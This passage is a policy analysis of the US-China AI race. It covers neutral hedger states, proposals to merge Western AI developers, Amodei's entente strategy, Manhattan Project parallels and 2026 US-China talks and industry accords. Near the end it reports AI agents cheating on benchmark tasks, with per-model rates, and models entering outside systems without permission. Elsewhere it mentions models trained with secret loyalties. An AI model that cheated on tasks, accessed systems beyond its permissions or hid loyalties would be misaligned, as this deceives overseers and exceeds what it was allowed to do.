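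The dependence is not complete, because the rivals still compete for partners, especially in Southeast Asia, as CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports. China's ambassador told the Dialogue that countries may choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That principle protects countries that want to deal with both rivals, but it also suits China as a seller that the United States is trying to keep out of other countries' markets. American officials may therefore not see a forum that repeats it as neutral.

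### What would disappear if hedgers joined a bloc

The rivals could easily find another place to hold talks, but a technical institute with access to both sides' products would be harder to replace. Singapore can buy American and Chinese models, run the same tests on both and publish the results. If it joined an American bloc that banned Chinese models, it could lose part of that access, and Beijing would have more reason to doubt its findings. Malaysia could go further and inspect the data centres where companies that serve both sides rent computing power. It could do this under its own laws, without asking either rival to admit inspectors at home.

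In Gan's model of a pause, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last about a year longer. A neutral institute that both governments already trusted could lower that cost. But it would not help detect secret work inside China or the United States, where anyone breaking the pause would be most likely to hide it.

Wayman linked hardening camps to war in the twentieth century, which is a separate reason to want some states to stay outside them. By mid-2026 two clubs were competing for these states. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories, including India, the Emirates and Singapore. El Salvador had joined days before it co-chaired the UN Dialogue. China's World AI Cooperation Organization had 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as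 running alongside the UN's work, not within it. Several participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the two clubs together would reinforce the habit of seeing AI governance as a contest between two sides.

Membership in Pax Silica does not yet mean taking sides. According to *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026), the declaration is not binding, and Singapore agreed in November 2026 to deepen its cooperation with China on AI. Membership would mean taking sides if a rule barred members from buying, testing or hosting the other side's systems.

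### Why hedgers can add to the danger

A neutral state that bargains with both blocs benefits from their rivalry, and its bargaining can set off a crisis. In 1955 Egypt was seeking Western money for a dam at Aswan, and it bought arms from the Soviet bloc. Washington withdrew its offer for the dam in July 1956, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal a week later, and by November Britain, France and Israel had attacked. A government that uses offers of American chips and Chinese models to bargain with each side could provoke a similar but smaller crisis, for example if Washington cut off its chip supply and the government turned to Beijing for protection.

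Countries that trade with everybody also attract smugglers. In 2003 American and allied officials intercepted parts for uranium centrifuges on their way to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made them for the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which shipped them through Dubai and employed a family of Swiss engineers. The Malaysian, Emirati and Swiss governments had not ordered this, but their open economies made it easier. Advanced chips are easier to resell than centrifuge parts because most buyers have an ordinary use for them. Some chips already reach China illegally through third countries.

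Some mediators also want what they are asking others to give up. Harries notes that several of the states that pressed hardest for disarmament in the 1960s had nuclear ambitions themselves. India, one of the eight, tested a nuclear device in 1974. Sweden was studying a bomb while it argued for a test ban in Geneva, and only abandoned the option around the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In AI, the Emirates have built their own language models and sought very large numbers of American chips. If they reached the frontier, they would become competitors and could no longer plausibly mediate.

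The Emirates also show how quickly a state can stop hedging. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and cut ties with Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This was a real gain for Washington because it closed a possible route for technology to reach China, but it also made the Emirates a less convincing go-between.

These objections apply most strongly to hedgers with large numbers of chips, and least to countries that offer testing, research and a place to meet. Singapore's testers would need some chips to study powerful models, but far fewer than a developer needs to train one. Limiting how much computing power hedgers could hold without inspection would therefore preserve most of their value as mediators. But Washington and Beijing would both have to accept the limit, and each would be tempted to exempt a country that leaned toward it.

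## Merging AI developers into national or allied projects

The US government could end the race among American frontier developers by combining OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the rest into one national project, and it could invite Britain, France, South Korea and other allies to join. In several of the race models, having fewer competitors is safer unless the remaining ones compete much harder.

A government can own AI developers without merging them. The American government built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, then opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with the first. The two laboratories designed rival warheads for decades.

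### What one Western project would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several. They find the overall effect of merging very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do harm.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to skip tests. Hadshar and Davidson expect this gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. A single project would also lose some safety benefits of competition, since rivals look for faults in each other's models and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than the others.

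The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would leave more time to pause when AI became dangerous. Suppose that pooled chips made American progress a quarter faster. After two years the project would have gained six months, doubling a six-month lead. But if the reorganisation held the project to half the separate companies' speed for the first six months, the gain after two years would be only about six weeks, and the project would need 18 months to catch up with where the companies would have been. If China merged its developers and also sped up by a quarter, a six-month lead would shrink to less than five months, because China would cover the same progress faster.

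Hadshar and Davidson suggest that China might respond to a merger by trying to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They also think that a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically harder to stop for safety reasons, even with a longer lead.

Merging involves a similar trade-off for security. A thief would want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract stronger attacks sooner, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to watch than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect merging to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

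Their main objection is that a merger concentrates power. Separate companies have the expertise to notice a rival's misconduct and a reason to expose it, and they sell access to their models because a competitor would otherwise take their customers. A single project could keep its best model to itself. Its leaders would work closely with the president and could more easily train the model to secretly serve one person, a danger Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties. Congress could require the project to share its models and publish its risk assessments, but a project that powerful could ignore the law. Companies are under stronger pressure to share because they would lose their business if they stopped selling good models.

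Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong, some of them serious. They assume that regulation can restrain separate companies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest rules and chip controls that his company, Anthropic, supported. This is only a limited objection to the assumption, since a government that cannot pass good rules might not run a good project either.

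China may also be unable to respond as strongly as feared. It has far less computing capacity than the United States, and merging its developers would not give it more chips.

The largest disagreement is over how likely loss of control is. Suppose that merging cut that risk by a third but added five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. Merging would then make sense only to someone who put the risk of losing control above 15 percent. Hadshar and Davidson put it below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept the rest of their argument and still favour merging.

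### Whether one project would be faster

A national project probably would not raise more money than the companies already do. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings. That is about 2 percent of American economic output, though some of the money goes abroad or to uses other than AI. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4 percent of output in its most expensive year. A merged AI project would gain mainly by pooling chips and methods that companies now keep from each other, and by avoiding duplicate experiments.

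Past projects give mixed evidence on whether a single project moves faster than competing ones. One agency, NASA, ran the American moon program, while Soviet design bureaus under Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei competed for money and for the mission. NASA landed astronauts in 1969 and the Soviet Union never did, but NASA also spent far more. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company that would sequence the genome in three years. The competition probably sped up the public project, which within months moved its target forward to 2003 and met it.

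Projects that many governments share on equal terms have a poorer record. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and divide the manufacturing among themselves. They planned to start it up in 2016, but in 2024 its managers put off the start of research until 2034. An allied AI project would probably move faster if one country led it, but the other members would have less control.

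The closest case within AI is Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Google released the first Gemini model that December and had one of the best models in the world by late 2025, so a merger need not slow developers down for long. But these laboratories already belonged to one company, and they were still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### An alliance that gains a lead and then offers terms

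Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held at the end of the Cold War.

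Amodei's reason is that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that limit. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with far better AI, because the rival might find the country's missile submarines or win without ever giving it a clear moment to retaliate.

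In his 2026 essay, Amodei argued that denying China chips would delay it by a few years, and that democracies could "spend" that time building AI more carefully. He wanted to govern the race between AI companies through common laws and industry standards rather than merge the companies.

The plan therefore depends on someone choosing to slow down while ahead, and in the Intelligence Rising games no team delayed its most advanced system for safety reasons. Today's lead of a few months is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants, but he expects China to remain several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. Amodei runs a company that would supply the coalition, though he also lists AI companies and democratic governments among those who might abuse the technology.

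The entente needs allies who trust its leader, and by mid-2026 that trust was weak. The coalition that most resembles it is Pax Silica, which the European Union decided to join in June (Brussels Report, 2026). But Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee while asking its partners to coordinate their own export controls. Pablo Chavez, a specialist quoted by the think tank CEPA, described this as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." A week after the European Union joined, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Commission was negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos model and making do with an OpenAI model in the meantime.

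Some Europeans think closer ties would make this worse. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that building European industry around American frontier models would lead to further capture. Access to AI is worth less to an ally if Washington can withdraw it.

### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Amodei within weeks. He argued that if democracies scale quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control, and he expects developers to build AGI before anyone learns how to control it.

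Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI that people can control, but could build AGI only after demonstrating quantitatively that it was safe. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they could press other countries to follow. The proposal needs less trust than a treaty, because a government that believed Tegmark would ban uncontrollable AI whatever its rival did. However, a government that doesn't believe him would have little reason to adopt it. Amodei accepts that AI could escape control, but he rejects the idea that theory alone shows this to be inevitable or even likely, and he thinks the odds of managing the risk are good.

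Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to avoid this dispute by starting from what advocates of racing themselves believe. The case for a race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions from these assumptions:

- China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete.
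- A decisive advantage over every other military and AI system requires a very sudden jump in ability, which leaves the least time to work out how to control the result.
- The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory could end American democracy.

They also think the United States could not keep such a project both secret and safe from attack. If China could steal the research, it would keep pace, and if it could not, it would have more reason to use force. It might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants to use a wide lead to allow more caution.

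One of their examples shows how much the risk of war matters. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. But if building also carried more than an 11 percent chance of starting an equally disastrous war, holding back would be safer.

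Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. They illustrate it by giving each state 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. The threshold is this low mostly because mutual restraint is worth 10 points. If it were worth only 3, the chance would have to be better than even, and a government that could not inspect its rival might not be that confident.

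An advocate of the entente can reject the assumption of a decisive advantage, since democracies might want a lead of a year or two for their economies and armies without expecting to overpower a nuclear state. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general lead in technology need not mean racing to superintelligence. But Amodei's plan relies on "robust military superiority", and a modest lead would give China less reason to accept the coalition's terms. A larger lead would make the plan work better but also give China more reason to stop it.

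*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would hinder joint safety research by the United States and China and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could have come near today's frontier, but merging the leading developers would not restrain the rest.

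### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project absorbed Britain's bomb effort. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade the United States to build one. The Americans soon overtook them and by early 1943 had stopped sharing most of their results. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute at Quebec that August. Britain sent many of its best scientists to America, and each country promised not to use the bomb on anyone else without the other's consent.

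The Quebec Agreement gave Britain less influence than its terms suggested. Britain consented to the atomic bombing of Japan in July 1945, when American preparations were well advanced, and Congress cut off nuclear cooperation the following year. A French or South Korean partner in an American AI project might likewise keep its rights only as long as the project needed its researchers.

The fear of a German bomb, which had started the project, disappeared before the American bomb was ready. In November 1944, American investigators following the army into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he had gone there out of concern about a German bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that its staff had never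 worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later.

The Manhattan Project continued after the threat of a German bomb had passed, but the United States was still at war with Japan. American planners had discussed the Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943, so beating Germany to the bomb had never been their only aim. This history suggests that a large project can outlive its original justification if its leaders have another one, not that a merged project can't stop once its purpose is gone. In AI, the promise of economic growth and military power could keep a project going even if China stopped racing.

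The Manhattan Project also cannot show that merged projects are harder to stop than separate ones, because nobody tried doing the same work through separate projects. A single project has one budget that a government can cut. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Stopping five companies would take five decisions or a new law. But Congress feared no rival in particle physics, and it would probably be slower to cancel a project that voters saw as their defence against China.

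The years that followed are a better test of the entente. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks people who favour racing what they would do with a lead of a year or two while their rivals caught up. The United States had a four-year lead with the atomic bomb. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and the United States would then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first. In August 1949 it tested a copy of the Nagasaki design. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was one of several people who had passed secrets to Moscow.

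Amodei can reply to Gwern that a leader in AI could have advantages that the United States lacked when it proposed the Baruch Plan. If AI helps to build better AI, the leader might pull further ahead while its rivals decide whether to accept its terms. The benefits on offer would also be much greater than those nuclear power offered in 1946. Still, the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a rival may respond to a leader's offer by trying harder to catch up.

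Other differences limit the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. AI companies already sell their models to much of the world and would resist handing them over, whereas the bomb had no customers. The bomb project also had a clear goal, a successful test, but an AI project could keep racing indefinitely because every model can be followed by a better one.

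### Proposals for government-run and joint projects in 2026

American opinion in 2026 ranged from support for full public ownership to opposition to any. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few very rich men. Adam Thierer disagrees in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), writing that every major communications technology has prompted similar calls for central control. Nationalisation would address Ackerman's objection to private power, but it would raise Hadshar and Davidson's concern about a project that answers to one president.

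The American government had not decided by early December what role to play. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) reports that President Trump gave a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, 120 days to recommend one. RAND advises the government to keep its options open. Its plan, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, includes monitoring AI at home and abroad, building tools to verify agreements and preparing for emergencies. This caution makes sense for mergers in particular, because a government can merge companies later if regulation fails but would struggle to recreate five independent companies after combining their staff, secrets and chips.

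Companies could also merge their efforts voluntarily. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified. Some people at frontier developers worry that regulators would treat cooperation between competitors as an antitrust violation, and Anthropic has asked for guidance on which safety work the law allows. Clear guidance would be a much smaller step than a merger and would leave the companies able to check each other.

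European governments have chosen to build a joint laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the European Future AI Lab will be a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding, and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The five American companies' capital spending for 2026 is several hundred times as large. Brookings thinks scattered national projects of a few billion dollars are unlikely to change much, which is a reason for European countries to pool theirs. At this size, however, the laboratory is more likely to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers than to become a third competitor at the frontier.

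Hadshar and Davidson suggest two arrangements between a full merger and an open race. A central project could train and test the most capable models and share nearly as capable ones with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. The second arrangement would address the pace of the race directly and leave several groups able to spot one another's mistakes.

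The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further. It would make research public, letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, under a capability limit set by Washington and Beijing. The group expects a race to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and a merged national project would protect against only extinction. But Plan A needs an agreement with Beijing, whereas Washington could merge its own companies without one.

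A single project for the whole world would remove the rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers this as a way to end a treaty that had restricted AI. Members would develop AI together and decide how much effort to put into safety, while everyone outside the project would remain under the old limits. This may require unprecedented cooperation between states, and a successful project could become more powerful than any of its members. If the treaty said that the limits could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

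## How companies and governments have behaved in the AI race since 2025

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has merged its frontier developers, so in late 2026 two states and about ten companies are still racing. A company may hurry because its government fears the rival state, or because its managers fear losing customers to a domestic competitor. Congress could ease the pressure among American companies with one law, but easing it between the two states would also require China's agreement.

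### China as an argument against American rules

American officials have often argued that safety rules would help China win the AI race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which promised to cut "red tape". Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to adopt AI faster, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

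Companies made similar arguments. OpenAI warned the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Lobbyists cited the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025.

The argument did not always work. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and that September California enacted a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some of the deregulation might have happened without competition from China. The Action Plan's instruction to take references to climate change, misinformation and diversity out of federal safety guidance had nothing to do with Chinese AI. Hegseth's order is better evidence of pressure from the race, because he openly accepted more risk from AI in return for speed.

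Abiri thinks the bargain fails even by its own standard because the lead it secures soon disappears. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Measured in time, however, China still trails by several months, so his premise is only partly right. A better reply is that some rules would barely reduce the lead. If a law added two weeks of testing before each release, and developers kept training their next models in the meantime, the American lead would shrink by two weeks in total rather than two weeks per model. A limit on training itself would reduce the lead much more.

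### Whether China is racing to AGI

The case against rules also assumes that China is trying to get to AGI first. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors doubt this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that Chinese leaders do not talk or act in public as if they were rushing towards superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for dominance came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 partly supports their view, since it concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services.

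Chinese companies fit this account less well. Most of the leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which a state guarding a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence in September 2025. The Wall Street Journal also reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, a sign of some secrecy.

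China's shortage of chips makes its intentions hard to judge. A government that wanted to race but had a seventh of its rival's computing capacity would probably also promote cheap models and practical applications, so China's present behaviour can't show what it would do with more chips.

American beliefs about China could also change how China behaves. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, and Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American officials could be wrong about China's aims in 2026 but right a few years later, partly because of their own actions.

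### Distillation and chip controls

In 2026 the United States and China quarrelled over whether Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

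If followers learn from the leader's products, a faster leader also speeds up its followers. Arbel and Tokson give an example that did not depend on copying outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. American companies could slow copying by restricting who may use their best models, but that would also keep out some of the independent researchers who look for dangerous behaviour.

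The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, later permitted sales of the stronger H200, and in November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Rendall et al. take the periods of looser controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either.

The controls may still have helped to separate the two blocs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. But Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry long before the main American controls began in October 2022, so the controls probably sped up a separation it already wanted.

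The consultant Paul Triolo argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that American policy had blocked progress on international AI safety rules and would keep doing so, because such rules cannot work without China. Events have partly contradicted him. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026 while the United States tightened its chip controls, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department moved to tighten them further. He was right, though, that the talks would not easily produce rules.

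### What the official talks produced

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official AI talks.

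Few people expected much when the US and China resumed AI talks in September 2026. Triolo predicted that the negotiators would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement, although officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents.

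Both governments then confirmed the line in almost identical sentences (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had discussed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

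The Shenzhen understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is broader than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much broader is unclear. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then spoke only of major operations. The difference matters because Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission, as Arbel and Tokson note. Such a drone would break a rule about all military decisions but perhaps not one about major operations.

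These agreements could prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments, but none of them limits how fast either country builds AI. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said that keeping American developers in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two countries have so far agreed on matters where neither loses ground to the other. A limit on speed would put one country behind if the other broke it, and each doubts that the other would comply.

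The agreements may also depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This is not very reassuring, given that the Geneva channel lapsed. The trade talks that host the AI dialogue also produced a tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

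### Anthropic's pause commitment and the call to pace

Anthropic is the clearest case of competitive pressure on a company's safety promises. It had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

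Competitors could mean Chinese companies as well as American ones, but the American ones are closer rivals. The leading developers change places on the rankings almost every month, according to Arbel and Tokson, while the best Chinese models trail by four to eight months. If Anthropic stopped for two months, it would lose customers to OpenAI or Google well before a Chinese company overtook it. So most of the pressure on this promise probably came from inside the American bloc. A law that slowed all the American developers could relieve that pressure, at least until Chinese developers caught up.

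Gan's model shows why it is hard for one company to keep a promise to slow down. If one of three equal developers arrives a year later than the other two, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to 17 percent, using Gan's main value for contest sensitivity. If all three delay by a year, each still has a 33 percent chance. Gan also finds that when one developer slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets part of the safety benefit.

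On these assumptions Anthropic's reasoning was sound, but every other developer could use the same reasoning to drop its own promises. The model also omits a drawback of the decision. When a company abandons a promise because it has become burdensome, its rivals have less reason to believe the next one, and a joint slowdown would require trust.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the frontier, or slowing the growth of the most capable models. This fits what Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors predicted, that companies will want rules that bind everyone even when they will not slow down alone. Trump played down the idea of a slowdown that month, saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

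Critics doubted that Amodei's call was sincere. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited its decision in February. Amodei's call alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a cynical company would also ask for a rule that covers its rivals. Anthropic's support for a specific limit that would hold back its own next model would be better evidence.

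Choosing a computing threshold for AI rules is difficult. In December, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that amount would have missed them. Regulators could measure what models can do instead, but they would need access to unreleased models, which Chinese and American inspectors would each find hard to get from the other country.

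### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

- Monitoring of each model's abilities and conduct during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems.
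- An internal team that checks whether this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor who checks it independently.
- A committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

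Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address speed, so in his model it does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from moving faster. If every developer spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe in his main example would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If they also agreed on a common pace, it would fall to about 4 percent.

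The accord could do a little more in practice than in Gan's model. Gan assumes that audits leave each developer free to move as fast as it likes, but a board that received a bad report might hold back an AI system until the company fixed the fault. Boards seem unlikely to do this when a competitor is about to release, and with no penalties, nobody can force them to.

Still, the accord shows that companies in a fierce race can accept shared duties when the burden falls on all of them. Part of the accord follows from the companies' own failures. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents during tests. The accord also shows how quickly a bloc leader can bring its main developers together, which several independent governments would have found harder. But no Chinese company signed, so even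 a strict version would bind only one side of the race.

### Differences within the American bloc

Competition with China does not seem to determine how careful American AI companies are. They all face the same rival state, but a test by the security company Gray Swan suggests that they behave very differently. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

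All four companies had signed the White House accord two months earlier. They work under the same government, compete with the same Chinese developers and mostly use the same kinds of chips, so the differences must come from the companies and their products. Rates can vary widely even within one company. Google made both the model with the highest rate and one with a rate about an eighth as high. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the company may have put less effort into correcting the model's behaviour.

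A low cheating rate is only a rough sign that a company has been careful. A more capable model may cheat less because it can solve more tasks honestly, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The comparison also cannot show the effect of pressure that all American companies share. If the race with China had doubled every company's cheating rate, the ranking would be the same.

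Chinese and American developers also differ in how careful they are. Triolo notes that some Chinese models came out without the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that companies such as Anthropic consider essential. But American models differ so much from one another that a bloc's average is a poor guide to how careless its worst member is. That member matters most if, as in Polborn's model, a single reckless competitor can cause the disaster.

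### The view that the race is mostly rhetoric

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. A country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival. They say knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last, and customers switch easily between models, so the first company to build something gains little lasting power. They accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed out of rivals' reach for decades. But those depend on factories and manufacturing skill, while AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

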